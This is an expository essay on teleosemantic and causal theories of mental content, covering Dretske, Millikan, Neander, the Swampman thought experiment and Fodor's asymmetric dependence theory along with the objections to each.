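In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske distinguished two ways a state can get an indicator function. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains that *systemic* functions come from the evolution of the species, while an individual gets *acquired* functions by learning. Dretske identified experiences with states that represent by their systemic functions, and thoughts, including beliefs, with states that represent by acquired ones. A child seeing a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult standing in the same place, because both inherited the same visual system. Only the adult, who has learned what trees are, believes it is a tree.

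Dretske compared learning to marking the dial of an instrument. The needle of an unmarked speedometer already varies with the speed of the car, but a driver can't use it to keep to a speed limit until the dial has numbers. Similarly, most people can see hundreds of colors but sort them into only a few dozen kinds. In animals, conditioning plays the role of marking the dial, as it did for the dog that learned to run to the door. Stich explains that Dretske counted the dog's inner state as a belief, or at least something close to one, because it represents something and helps to shape what the dog does.

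A speedometer can also illustrate why two identical states might have different contents. Suppose that an instrument counts how often a wheel turns, and that its needle is in the position for 10 turns a second. What speed this represents depends on the wheel for which the makers designed it:

| Circumference of the wheel | Distance covered in a second | Speed represented |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 10 × 2.0 m = 20 m | 72 km/h |
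| 2.2 m | 10 × 2.2 m = 22 m | 79.2 km/h |

If the dials are unmarked, the two instruments are exactly alike inside and out. They are in the same state, but one represents 72 km/h and the other 79.2 km/h.

So far, this difference could be due to present surroundings, since the instruments are in cars with different wheels. Suppose a mechanic moves the instrument made for the smaller wheel into the car with the larger one. When the wheel turns 10 times a second, the car is doing 79.2 km/h, so the needle's position now correlates with that speed. But the position still represents 72 km/h, because the instrument's makers designed it to indicate that speed, so the reading is wrong by 7.2 km/h. If the content depended on the present car, moving the instrument would have changed what the position represents, and there would be no error.

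Dretske thought that the same is true of brains, with evolution or learning in place of the makers. In a passage McIntyre quotes, Dretske wrote that two physically indistinguishable heads could have different histories, so that one "is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not." But the step from instruments to brains needs an argument. The speedometer has a content only because people intend to read it in a certain way, and an internalist can say that a thought doesn't get its content like this.

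Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith have proposed that recent selection determines a trait's function, because functions can change. A penguin's flippers, for example, no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' wings did. If learned functions also change in this way, a teleosemanticist can explain why Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O on the morning after his move to Twin Earth but not many years later. She would still have to say how much new learning is needed to change what the word refers to.

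### Millikan on the users of a signal

For Dretske, the content of a state depends on what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan's theory, which dates from 1984, gives more weight to what happens after the state is produced. In her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has adapted each to the other. For example, a beaver that senses danger and slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the nearby beavers that dive in response are consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be its visual system and the consumer the system that controls its limbs.

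The consumer's job then helps to determine the content. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau describes monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses make sense if there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, so each call is true if that predator is present. Millikan would treat the magnetic bacteria in the same way. On her view, as DeLancey presents it in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnetosomes direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not toward the north. Following the field helped their ancestors only when it led to water without oxygen.

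Millikan looks at the past occasions on which the consumers of signals did what led to their survival as a type, and asks how the signals had to correspond to the world for this to happen. The correspondence usually follows a rule that covers many signals. A honeybee's dance varies in length and direction, and the bees that watch it find nectar when these match the distance and direction of the flowers. A dance that no bee has performed before can therefore still have content, because the rule assigns it one.

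The signals need not have been reliable. Most of a beaver's splashes might be false alarms, as long as enough of them coincided with real danger to make diving worthwhile. This is an advantage over Dretske's theory, which required a perfect correlation between a signal and what it signals while the signal was acquiring its function.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that functions can't explain truth and falsity. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it isn't false. They think teleosemantics explains how inner states help an animal deal with its surroundings, but not how they can describe those surroundings correctly or incorrectly. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this may be a problem for theories that simply add a function to a correlation, as Dretske's and Neander's seem to, but not for Millikan's. A heart can pump blood without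 corresponding to anything, whereas the bee's dance guides other bees by corresponding to where the food is. When it doesn't correspond, it fails in the way a false statement does. This seems a good answer for truth and falsity, although someone could still doubt whether a state that is false in this sense is enough like a belief.

### Millikan and Neander on the frog

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in the wild is often a fly. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the frog's visual state represents. On Millikan's method, the state's consumer is the system that controls the tongue, whose function is to provide food. That system succeeded in the past only when there was food where the state occurred, so the state represents that there is frog food there.

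Karen Neander, in work from 2013 and 2017, returned to Dretske's idea that content depends on how a state arises, but replaced his indication with causation. A sensory state R represents C, on her account, if two conditions hold:

1. Natural selection favored the sensory system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favored it for producing R in response to something nearer, such as the light reflected from C, this was because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

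The second condition is her answer to the problem of the chair. Our ancestors' eyes responded to light as a way of responding to objects, and didn't respond to objects as a way of responding to light. The first condition explains why she disagrees with Millikan about the frog. A frog's visual system does not respond to whether a thing is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favored it for doing so. It responds to small, dark, moving things, and this is what the state represents. The two theories count different cases as mistakes:

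| What sets off the frog's state | Millikan: "frog food there" | Neander: "something small, dark and moving there" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A speck of dirt blowing past | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, when the frog has brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |

On Neander's account, a frog with a mouthful of dirt has made no mistake, which may seem strange. She can reply that the frog saw correctly, and that she is describing what vision scientists need. They explain how an animal first represents an object's visible features and only afterward, if at all, what the object is good for.

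Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary color-blind creatures, supports her. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in it, so each morning they climb a hill where they can see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are no snorf around. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and may never have seen a snorf or be able to recognize one. Millikan accepts the result, and points out that a tortoise could never think of something as food if animals could represent only what affects their senses. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. Although it is a better reason for us, the flag example suggests that the kimu don't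 climb for that reason.

Neander's theory therefore seems preferable for perception. It can't explain all thought, because people can think about tomorrow, which hasn't caused anything yet. Neander offered it only for sensory states, so philosophers may still have to explain the content of concepts by how people use them.

### Whether selection leaves content indeterminate

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of two contents a state has when both apply to the same things in the animal's environment. Suppose that every fly in a frog's pond is small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things will then eat the same meals, so selection will favor them equally. We can describe the function of the frog's visual system as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. If the content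 depends on which description we prefer, the frog's history doesn't determine it.

Neander and Millikan can both reply that two properties can play different causal roles even if they always occur together. The frog's eyes respond to a fly's size and movement, but not to its membership in the order Diptera, and the fly's dark color does not nourish the frog. So there is a fact about which property played which role, and each theory picks out one of the properties as the content.

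Neander raised a harder problem, which doesn't depend on properties that always occur together. Suppose a change in the hemoglobin of some antelopes increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found better summer pasture and so became healthier and had more offspring. Natural selection favored the change because of all these effects, so each has some claim to be its function. The frog's visual system also has a chain of useful effects. It responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps the frog catch them, which feeds it. Neander takes the content from the beginning of this chain, and Millikan takes it from further along. Others base the content on more of the chain. Nicholas Agar proposes that the state represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez argues that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which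 would be something like a fly.

Millikan's choice may also make content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a hungry crow standing nearby, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. She answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that correspond to them. This reply makes content depend on the state's producer as well as its consumer, which brings her closer to Neander. She also needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't exclude food, since the frog can't see nutritional value either.

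Each of these theories gives the frog's state a definite content, so Fodor was wrong if he meant that teleosemantics must leave that content open. But the theories assign different contents given the same history. A theorist who wants a single content must therefore add a principle about which part of the history counts, and defend it on other grounds, as Neander does by appealing to the science of vision. This disagreement does little to support internalism, because on all of these theories the content depends on what happened to the frog's ancestors.

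Another option is to accept some indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in it, and Karl Bergman argues that in the frog's case it is mild, more like the vagueness of ordinary words than a complete lack of meaning. Bergman thinks there are good reasons to expect human beliefs to be more definite. Accepting indeterminacy is sensible for frogs, which have no use for the difference between a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. But people do distinguish them, so anyone who takes Bergman's view has to explain how learning makes our thoughts more precise than the frog's visual states.

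## Swampman: a duplicate without a past

If a brain state gets its content from the history of the thinker or the thinker's ancestors, a duplicate with no past would have no thoughts, even if it matched a person exactly. Davidson described such a duplicate in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson did not claim the example was original, and *Swampman*, a post on the Brains blog, traces the idea to Christopher Boorse, Stich and others in the 1970s.

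Davidson held that Swampman still can't recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember the house. He also doesn't mean anything by the sound "house", because he never learned it in circumstances that could have given it a meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by any of his words and has no thoughts.

The claims about recognition and memory are easy to accept, since nobody can remember what never happened to them. The claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all is much harder to accept. Davidson made it because he thought words and thoughts get connected to things through causal contact with them. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, makes someone hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thought that all language and thought must rest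 on some such past contact.

But Swampman, too, would say "there's the moon" when he saw the moon and not otherwise. All he lacks is a past in which he acquired the habit, and it isn't obvious why that should matter. In an earlier essay, *First Person Authority*, Davidson imagined two people with no common language trying to understand each other. The interpreter has only the speaker's sounds and the events around them to go on, and Davidson called the speaker's past social situation irrelevant. Someone interpreting Swampman this way would have the same evidence as someone interpreting Davidson, and would translate his words the same way. Davidson could answer that this interpreter wrongly takes Swampman to have a past, but then he needs to explain why that mistake would make the translation wrong.

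### Learning or evolution

In 1984, Millikan had also imagined an accidental double of a person and said that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that her reason was the double's lack of an evolutionary history, whereas Davidson's was that Swampman has learned nothing.

On her view, natural selection gave human brains the functions of developing concepts, forming beliefs and removing contradictions, but nothing gave Swampman's brain a function. She remarks that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. So there is no correct or incorrect way for him to use it. She infers that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore that he doesn't think.

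These reasons give different results for other cases. A newborn baby has an evolutionary history but has learned very little. Swampman, ten years after the lightning, would have learned a great deal and would still have no evolutionary history. Davidson said in a footnote that he wasn't denying that an accidental or artificial creature could think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a suitable causal history. Other theories imply different answers about when he would begin to have beliefs:

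| Theory | What Swampman lacks at first | When he would begin to have beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | Causal contact with the things he seems to talk about | After enough dealings with them, though Davidson didn't say how many |
| Dretske's | Inner states with functions that come from learning | Presumably once learning had given some of his inner states such functions |
| Millikan's | A brain that selection shaped for thinking | Apparently never, though his descendants might have them |
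| Versions of teleosemantics that count learning and short-term survival as selection | Any selection at all | Perhaps by the end of his first morning |

On all these theories except Millikan's, Swampman could go from having no beliefs to having many while his abilities stayed much the same. He can find his way around the house on the first day, and after a month of living there he also counts as knowing the house. This is not a contradiction, since a person can gain a property without changing internally, as a man does when he becomes a grandfather. Still, we usually expect a new belief to make someone ready to do something new, whereas Swampman could already do these things before he had the beliefs.

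### The objection to historical theories

Davidson used Swampman to illustrate his view. Many later philosophers have used him to attack views of that kind:

1. As soon as he comes into existence, Swampman has some beliefs.
2. If historical theories of content are true, a being without a past has no beliefs.
3. So historical theories of content are false.

The critic needs to show only that Swampman has at least one belief. She can concede that he has no thoughts about Davidson's wife, whom he has never met, as long as he believes that the ground under his feet is wet. Her evidence is that he steps onto a dry patch and, if asked why, gives a sensible answer. If anyone else did this, we would conclude that they had beliefs.

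Davidson, Millikan and Dretske all reject the first premise. William Lycan once proposed that philosophers stop mentioning Swampman, because some find it obvious that he has thoughts and others find it obvious that he doesn't. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, another blog post, traces some of these reactions to how unlikely he is. His lungs suit the local air, his eyes suit the local light, and his words match those of local speakers. Normally, only a history could explain such a good fit, so we may credit him with thoughts because we partly forget that he has no history.

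Dretske tried to weaken the premise by comparing Swampman to a duplicate car. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* (Ryder, 2010) describes the example, in which a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on its fuel gauge rises and falls with the fuel level but doesn't have the function of indicating it, so Dretske held that the needle doesn't represent the fuel. He hoped that people who agreed about the gauge would say the same about Swampman's brain. An internalist can reply, as she did about the speedometer, that the gauge has content only because people use it.

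Ryder has a better comparison, in which chance also produces Swampwoman. She looks just like Millikan, but her brain matches Millikan's only poorly, so she copes badly with the world. Ryder thinks we would say that her "concepts" aren't clearly about anything, rather than credit her with a mass of false beliefs about cats and water. But if someone had scrambled Millikan's own brain into exactly the same state, we would be much more inclined to say that Millikan now had many false beliefs about her family and her cats. The two brains are alike, so only the past can explain why we judge them differently.

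This is good evidence that we use people's pasts to decide what their mistakes are about. It is weaker evidence about Swampman, who makes no more mistakes than Davidson did. Ryder grants that Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but denies that they have contents that could be true or false. On his view, we can assign them contents for convenience because Swampman's inner model of the house happens to fit it, just as a hiker could use a rock as a map if it happened to match the shape of the terrain. But it is hard to see what makes a state a belief if it can't be true or false.

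### Kinds that history holds together

Millikan worried that the dispute over Swampman might be merely verbal. William James told of a camping party that walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept turning to face them. Whether they went around the squirrel depends only on what "go around" means. Similarly, an ordinary person's thinking involves an evolutionary history, a history of learning, certain brain wiring and certain responses to the world. Swampman has the wiring, and arguably the responses, but neither history, so perhaps we can choose whether to call what he does "thinking".

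To show that the question is about more than a word, she appealed to what she calls real kinds. These are groups whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about some by studying others. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner constitution. Frogs vary genetically, but they are alike because they inherit copies of genes from the same ancestors and natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. This is why a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one.

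Swampman and Davidson belong to a real kind because at first they have exactly the same constitution. Someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson spoke French with an accent. Davidson and his neighbor also belong to a real kind, the human species, because they share ancestry. But neither reason connects Swampman with the neighbor. One might object that humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably did, so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts the inference but says it holds only as a matter of logic, since no causal process links the human species to Swampman. She concludes that human psychology is not about him or his inner states.

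This shows that Swampman isn't human. To show that he has no beliefs, Millikan needs to assume that a common history also makes believers alike. But she says that a thing can belong to more than one real kind. Believers might form a kind because of how their inner states interact, whatever produced those states.

Neander's paper in the same 1996 issue of *Mind and Language* compares Swampman with Swampcow, a chance duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so Swampcow isn't a cow. Nobody thinks our first impression that it is one refutes biology. If psychologists classify mental states by their history, our first impression that Swampman has them shouldn't refute psychology either.

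The comparison does show that a respectable science can classify things by their history rather than by their appearance. But much that is true of a cow doesn't depend on its ancestors. Swampcow would weigh as much as the original, and a farmer could milk it. Someone who thinks that Swampman has beliefs will say that believing, like giving milk and unlike being a cow, doesn't depend on history.

Millikan also argued, without relying on kinds, that only history can determine what a thought refers to. The obvious alternative is that Swampman's thought is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to have it when he meets her. His later behavior can't settle whom the thought is about, since he might mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out. So we have to consider what he *would* do in other circumstances, and Millikan challenged her opponents to say which circumstances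 count. He wouldn't recognize the wife in a perfect disguise, and he would mistake a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one. Her opponents can't simply exclude such cases as abnormal, because what is normal for humans isn't necessarily normal for Swampman, and he has no past of his own to provide a standard.

She admitted that demanding an answer from the other side is not the best way to argue. Even if nobody can answer her, this may show only that Swampman's thoughts are less definite than Davidson's, not that he has none.

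### Whether the case is too silly to discuss

Dennett, writing in the same issue, refused to take the example seriously. He asked whether something atom for atom like a shark would be a shark if a cow had given birth to it. A biologist would take this question for a joke, and Dennett thought questions about Swampman deserved the same response.

Millikan reports that biologists also laugh at Swampman for a chemical reason. Large molecules such as hemoglobin don't form when the right amino acids happen to collide, because they need a long series of enzymes acting in the right order. She then suggests, as comic relief, that physics might allow Swampman after all, since its basic laws work equally well in both directions of time. A body that had decomposed in a swamp could in principle reassemble itself if every particle reversed its motion. But this Swampman would live backwards, remembering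 what he was about to do, and light would stream out of his eyes, so Millikan concludes that he may be impossible.

This excludes at most one way of making Swampman. A being can be extremely improbable without being impossible, and the objection doesn't depend on how he came about, as long as he has no relevant past. The claim that thoughts *must* have a history applies to every possible thinker, so strange cases are fair tests of it. The objection has less force against Dennett, because he doesn't think there are strict conditions for having beliefs.

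### Possible and actual counterexamples

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau argues that our intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. He used to say that a powerful theory could justify overruling them. In the paper, he says that we ordinarily associate the word "belief" with a certain role, and that science has to find out which states fill it. Chemists found that H₂O fills the role we associate with "water", and their discovery doesn't become doubtful because XYZ might have filled it in some other possible world. Papineau claims that states with a history of selection fill the belief role in the actual world, and that a merely possible Swampman is no evidence against this.

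Actual Swamppeople would be counterexamples to Papineau's claim about belief. He allows that scientists could dismiss a few exceptions for the sake of a simple theory, as they might dismiss rare molecules of heavy water. But if there were many Swamppeople, states without a history would often fill the belief role, and his claim would be false.

Papineau left open whether the imaginary Swampman has beliefs, and thought that teleosemantics was compatible with either answer. If "belief" is rigid, as Kripke held "water" to be, it refers in every possible world to the sort of state that plays the role of belief in ours, and Swampman has no beliefs. If it instead refers in each world to whatever state plays that role there, Swampman does have beliefs.

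This is a good reply for someone who only wants to know what actual beliefs are. It gives much less support to historical externalism, which implies that duplicates could think differently because of their pasts. If Swampman would have the same beliefs as Davidson, their different pasts don't affect what they think. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson remarked in 2002 that teleosemantics, understood in Papineau's way, was hardly different from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever fills a certain causal role.

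Peters, in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (2014), tried to supply the actual cases that Papineau had said would matter:

1. At some time in the past, a creature acquired by mutation an inner state R, of a kind that no creature had ever had before. Things of type X set it off, and it made the creature respond to them in a way that helped it survive.
2. The creature passed R on to its offspring, who responded to X in just the same way.
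3. In the offspring, R had a short history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that it represented X.
4. In the first creature, R had no such history, so teleosemantics implies that it represented nothing.

Unlike Swampman, the first creature had ancestors and was not an exact duplicate of its offspring. Peters replies that it responded to X just as its offspring did, and that R itself had no past. Since every new type of representation must have begun in some creature, he concludes that the world has contained many creatures like Swampman. Even if evolution is gradual, a very slight change could have produced the first state that represented anything.

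The logic is sound, but the example is less persuasive than the original Swampman case. Swampman talks and plans as we do, so he seems to think. Few people have a firm opinion about whether a primitive animal's new inner state represented anything before the animal had offspring, so a teleosemanticist can deny that it did without saying anything very surprising.

Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that if the first R represented nothing, representing X can't have helped the creature survive, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have favored representing X. The teleosemanticist can reply that selection favored R for its useful effects when X was present. Similarly, the first hearts helped animals by pumping blood before pumping was their function. Peters objects that selection only spreads a trait and adds nothing to it. That is true of the trait's intrinsic properties,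 but a trait can gain a function without those changing, just as a person can become a grandparent.

### Whether it would be wrong to eat Swamppeople

Papineau recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him reconsider the standard replies. Sundt-Ohlsen argued that if Swamppeople have no minds, it should be all right to kill and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows and pigs are conscious too, and don't object to killing them painlessly. Killing a person is clearly worse because people make plans, form relationships and pursue projects, none of which Swamppeople can do on the teleosemantic theory.

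Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson had raised a similar problem with a medical example, in which surgeons can put silicon implants in the brains of patients who have lost the ability to form certain beliefs. One night, a perfect replica of an implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and the surgeons use it by mistake. It works exactly as the designed one would have. If the patient later found out, it would be absurd for her to complain that her implant had no history of selection. Yet teleosemantics seems to imply that the implant has failed to restore her beliefs.

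Papineau answered that we care about the role that beliefs and desires play in our lives, not about what fills it. He compared this with a traveler dying of thirst who comes to a pool of XYZ. She would drink it even though it isn't water, and her drinking it wouldn't show that water isn't H₂O. In actual people, the role and the history always go together, so we have to choose between them only in imaginary cases, and there we choose the role.

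The answer works even for theorists like Millikan who deny that Swampman has any beliefs. They can say that he has no plans, strictly speaking, but does have whatever it is about plans that makes it wrong to kill someone who has them. But then the strict sense of "belief" matters less than it seemed to. We wanted to know whether Swampman has beliefs partly to work out how we ought to treat him, and whether he has them in the strict sense makes no difference to that.

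### Papineau's later argument from natural kinds

In 2022 Papineau gave up his neutrality and argued that Swampman would definitely have no beliefs. By then Peter Schulte had questioned the comparison with water. Being H₂O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. Schulte argued that a brain state's present structure, rather than its history of selection, explains in the same way what the state does now. Swampman's brain has the same structure as the original's.

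Papineau replied that Schulte was asking for the wrong kind of explanation. The members of a natural kind share many properties, and we want to know why those properties go together. The answer isn't always something inside each member:

| Kind | Example | Why the members are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Water | They have the same molecular structure |
| Historical | Copies of *Moby Dick*, tigers | They descend from the same original |
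| Functional | Animals that catch insects in flight, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies | Similar selection pressures shaped them separately |

Papineau put representation in the last group. Systems that represent share many features across the animal world. A monkey can recognize a leopard from many angles and in different lights, its visual system works out edges and distances before shapes, and conditioning adjusts its responses. These systems are alike because natural selection repeatedly favored ways of fitting behavior to circumstances, not because they all came from one ancestor. Complex eyes alone evolved dozens of times. So he concluded that this history of selection is the essence of representation, and that "belief" names a kind that includes none of Swampman's states.

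This improves on Millikan's argument because it offers a reason to think that history makes all believers alike, not just humans. But even if history explains why believers are alike, it is doubtful that each believer must have that history. Suppose a swallow formed by chance and spent the summer catching flies. Papineau's account implies that it would not be an aerial insectivore, since selection hadn't shaped it to be one. In the ordinary sense of the words, it plainly would be. Papineau could reply that he is using "aerial insectivore" for the natural kind and not in its ordinary sense. But then Swampman might lack beliefs only in a special sense, and have them in the ordinary one.

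### Swampman in the laboratory

In *What really lives in the swamp?*, a recent paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Richmond accepts that Swampman is not a counterexample. Even if attributing representations to him were the best way to explain his behavior, it wouldn't follow that he had any. Scientists model traffic as a fluid, for example, even though it isn't one. Richmond instead proposes using Swampman to find out what scientific explanations depend on.

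He compares the method to experiments that remove something and look for an effect. Damage to one part of the brain can leave people unable to recognize an object but still able to reach for it, which suggests that reaching doesn't depend on that part. Researchers have shown frogs dummy prey in order to find out which features of a fly make a frog snap. Nobody complains that the dummies aren't real flies, because the point is to learn about the frog. In the same way, Richmond wants to remove the history from a person and see whether cognitive science still works:

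1. Send Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman, washed and dressed, to another, without telling the scientists which is which.
2. Both laboratories use the same methods, and both explain how their subject remembers, finds his way and tells things apart by describing what his brain states represent.
3. The explanations of Swampman are as successful as those of Davidson, and for the same reasons.
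4. So such explanations don't depend for their success on a history of selection.
5. If we should define representation by what these explanations need, the definition should not mention a history of selection.

Experiments of this kind can mislead if something else makes up for the missing part, as when another area of the brain takes over after an injury. Richmond finds nothing that could make up for Swampman's missing history, especially since the scientists don't know that it is missing. Some teleosemanticists might say that Swampman begins to acquire a selection history within hours, through learning. Richmond replies that we could send him to the laboratory sooner. And if a few hours are enough for the explanations to succeed, it is hard to see what millions of years of evolution contributed to them.

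This objection is better than the original because it doesn't assume that Swampman has beliefs. It is most damaging to philosophers such as Neander, who defend a historical account of representation by arguing that cognitive science needs one. They would have to name something that the scientists could explain about Davidson but not about Swampman.

Dretske could point to a difference between Davidson and Swampman. Suppose that Davidson flinches at wasps because one stung him as a boy. Both laboratories find the same circuit, and both conclude that it came to control the flinch because it had once signaled a wasp that stung. That is true of Davidson but not of Swampman, who was never stung. Richmond sets such explanations aside because he is asking how a brain supports an ability, not how the brain acquired it. But for Dretske, a belief explains why an inner state came to control a movement,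 so he would not agree that the laboratories had explained Swampman's behavior equally well.

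## Theories that fix content without history

Swampman has no past, but he does have dispositions, such as to say "water" when someone shows him water. Fodor thought facts like these are enough to give thoughts their content. If he was right, content can depend on the world without depending on the past, and nobody has to deny that Swampman thinks.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor supposed that people think in an inner language, Mentalese. Let COW be the Mentalese symbol that we hope means cow. Cows cause COW to occur in a farmer's mind, but so does a horse that she sees at dusk and takes for a cow. To solve the disjunction problem, Fodor has to explain why COW doesn't mean cow-or-horse-at-dusk. According to Cohen, in *Information and Content*, Fodor's fullest statement of his theory, from 1990, implies that a symbol S has the property p as its content if:

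1. It is a law that things with p cause S.
2. Things with p have actually caused some occurrences of S.
3. For any other property q, if things actually cause S because they have q, then the law connecting q with S depends asymmetrically on the law connecting p with S.

A law L₁ depends asymmetrically on a law L₂ if two conditionals are true:

- If L₂ did not hold, L₁ would not hold either.
- If L₁ did not hold, L₂ would still hold.

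These laws hold only when other things are equal, so a cow that nobody notices is not a counterexample. If cows didn't cause COW in the farmer, horses at dusk wouldn't either, because they cause it only by looking like cows. But if she learned to recognize horses in poor light, cows would still cause COW and horses wouldn't. So COW means cow, and she is mistaken when a horse causes it.

Fodor's theory requires the dependence to hold at a single time, so how someone acquired a symbol makes no difference. A child might learn about aardvarks entirely from pictures, so that aardvarks would never have caused AARDVARK in her if pictures hadn't done so first. Fodor replied that once she has the symbol, pictures cause it only because aardvarks would.

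### The clause about actual causes

Fodor's second condition does refer to what has actually happened. He tried adding it because of Twin Earth. Oscar₁ would apply WATER to XYZ as readily as to H₂O, and neither disposition depends on the other. Judged by his dispositions alone, WATER therefore seems to mean H₂O-or-XYZ. But only H₂O has ever caused WATER in him, so if a symbol can mean only what has actually caused it, his doesn't mean XYZ. The condition may not exclude H₂O-or-XYZ, though, since every sample of H₂O is also a sample of H₂O-or-XYZ. To exclude it, Fodor would have to require that a symbol with that meaning has actually been caused by both H₂O and XYZ.

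The clause is also a problem for thoughts about unicorns, because no unicorn has ever caused anything. Fodor could say that UNICORN is a compound of simpler symbols, but his original theory explained it more directly by saying that unicorns *would* cause the symbol if there were any. Swampman's thoughts about water raise a similar problem, because water has not yet caused any of them. By 1994 Fodor had given up the clause. He held that Swampman thinks that it is Wednesday and that water is wet, because "it's the counterfactuals that count for content" (counterfactuals are statements about what would happen if things were different).

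Jesse Prinz, by contrast, included causal history in his theory. As Artiga (2012) explains, Prinz worried that a concept of water would covary with XYZ as well as with H₂O. He therefore required that a concept's content be among the things that originally caused the thinker to acquire the concept.

Without such a clause, Fodor needed another way to distinguish the twins' thoughts. His official answer in 1994 was that XYZ is contrary to the laws of nature, but he admitted that this doesn't cover every case, since jadeite and nephrite are both real. He had also suggested that WATER means just H₂O for people who could never reach any XYZ, but means both if it is only an accident that they haven't come across it. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, tests this suggestion by imagining two ancient communities in the same wood, one with only H₂O and the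 other with only XYZ, and no way to travel between them. Aydede asks what we should say if a taboo keeps them from using the mountain pass, or if their descendants will be able to cross it in twenty generations. The suggestion would also leave UNICORN without content, since nobody can reach a unicorn.

Fodor's other answer was that WATER picks out only H₂O in situations where Oscar₁ can tell the liquids apart. But someone who has learned to do this has new dispositions and is no longer Oscar₂'s duplicate, so such situations can't show how Oscar₁'s present dispositions depend on one another. Aydede concludes that on Fodor's theory both twins think about H₂O-or-XYZ, and thinks we should perhaps welcome this. His conclusion also means that a theory most philosophers regard as externalist makes this content narrow.

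Aydede describes an alternative that considers only situations resembling the thinker's actual surroundings. If we consider Dretske's magnetic bacteria anywhere on Earth, their magnets track magnetic north but not oxygen-free water, because in the southern hemisphere magnetic north is toward the surface. If we consider only the northern hemisphere, their magnets track oxygen-free water too. Similarly, Oscar₁'s symbol tracks H₂O if we consider only places like Earth. Aydede accepts that how much of the surroundings we hold fixed depends on what we want to explain.

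This makes content depend on the present world rather than the past, but it also implies that an Earth speaker who arrived on Twin Earth last night would already be thinking about XYZ when he asked for water at breakfast. Most externalists deny this. So a theory without history must imply either that the twins have the same thoughts or that a traveler's thoughts change overnight.

### Whether the dependence is asymmetric

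Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, doubts that Fodor's two conditionals are true together. His example is a shrew that looks like a mouse, but the farmer's horse will do as well. Both animals cause COW by presenting a cow-like look, so there are three places where a link could break:

| What changes | Do cows cause COW? | Do horses at dusk cause COW? |
|---|---|---|
| The cow-like look stops causing COW | No | No |
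| Cows stop looking like cows, perhaps because of a disease | No | Yes |
| Horses at dusk stop looking like cows | Yes | No |

Fodor's first conditional is that if cows didn't cause COW, horses at dusk wouldn't either. This is true if we imagine the change in the first row, but false if we imagine the one in the second. His other conditional is that if horses at dusk didn't cause COW, cows still would. This is true with the change in the third row, but false with the one in the first. No single change makes both conditionals true. Fodor could specify which change to imagine for each conditional, and Cummins admits that he has no decisive answer, but he finds it hard to believe that a symbol means cow *because* such a contrived pair of conditionals is true.

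Putnam makes a related objection in *A Theory of Reference*. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor's theory requires that if pretenders stopped having this effect, real soldiers would still have it. But nobody can infallibly detect pretenders, so the most likely way for them to stop prompting the word would be for "soldier" to mean something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either. Fodor can't stipulate that the word keeps its meaning, because meaning is what he is trying to explain.

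The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a well-placed microelectrode could probably produce COW in the farmer's brain even if cows couldn't. The electrode's link to COW wouldn't depend on the link between cows and COW, so the third condition would fail for nearly every symbol in an actual brain. Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for content, not necessary, so such cases don't refute him. But if actual brains never meet the conditions, the theory doesn't explain anyone's thoughts. The encyclopedia also reports a suspicion that the theory is circular. COW is a chemical event in the brain, and it is odd that horses could cause it only because cows can, unless the reason is that COW already means cow.

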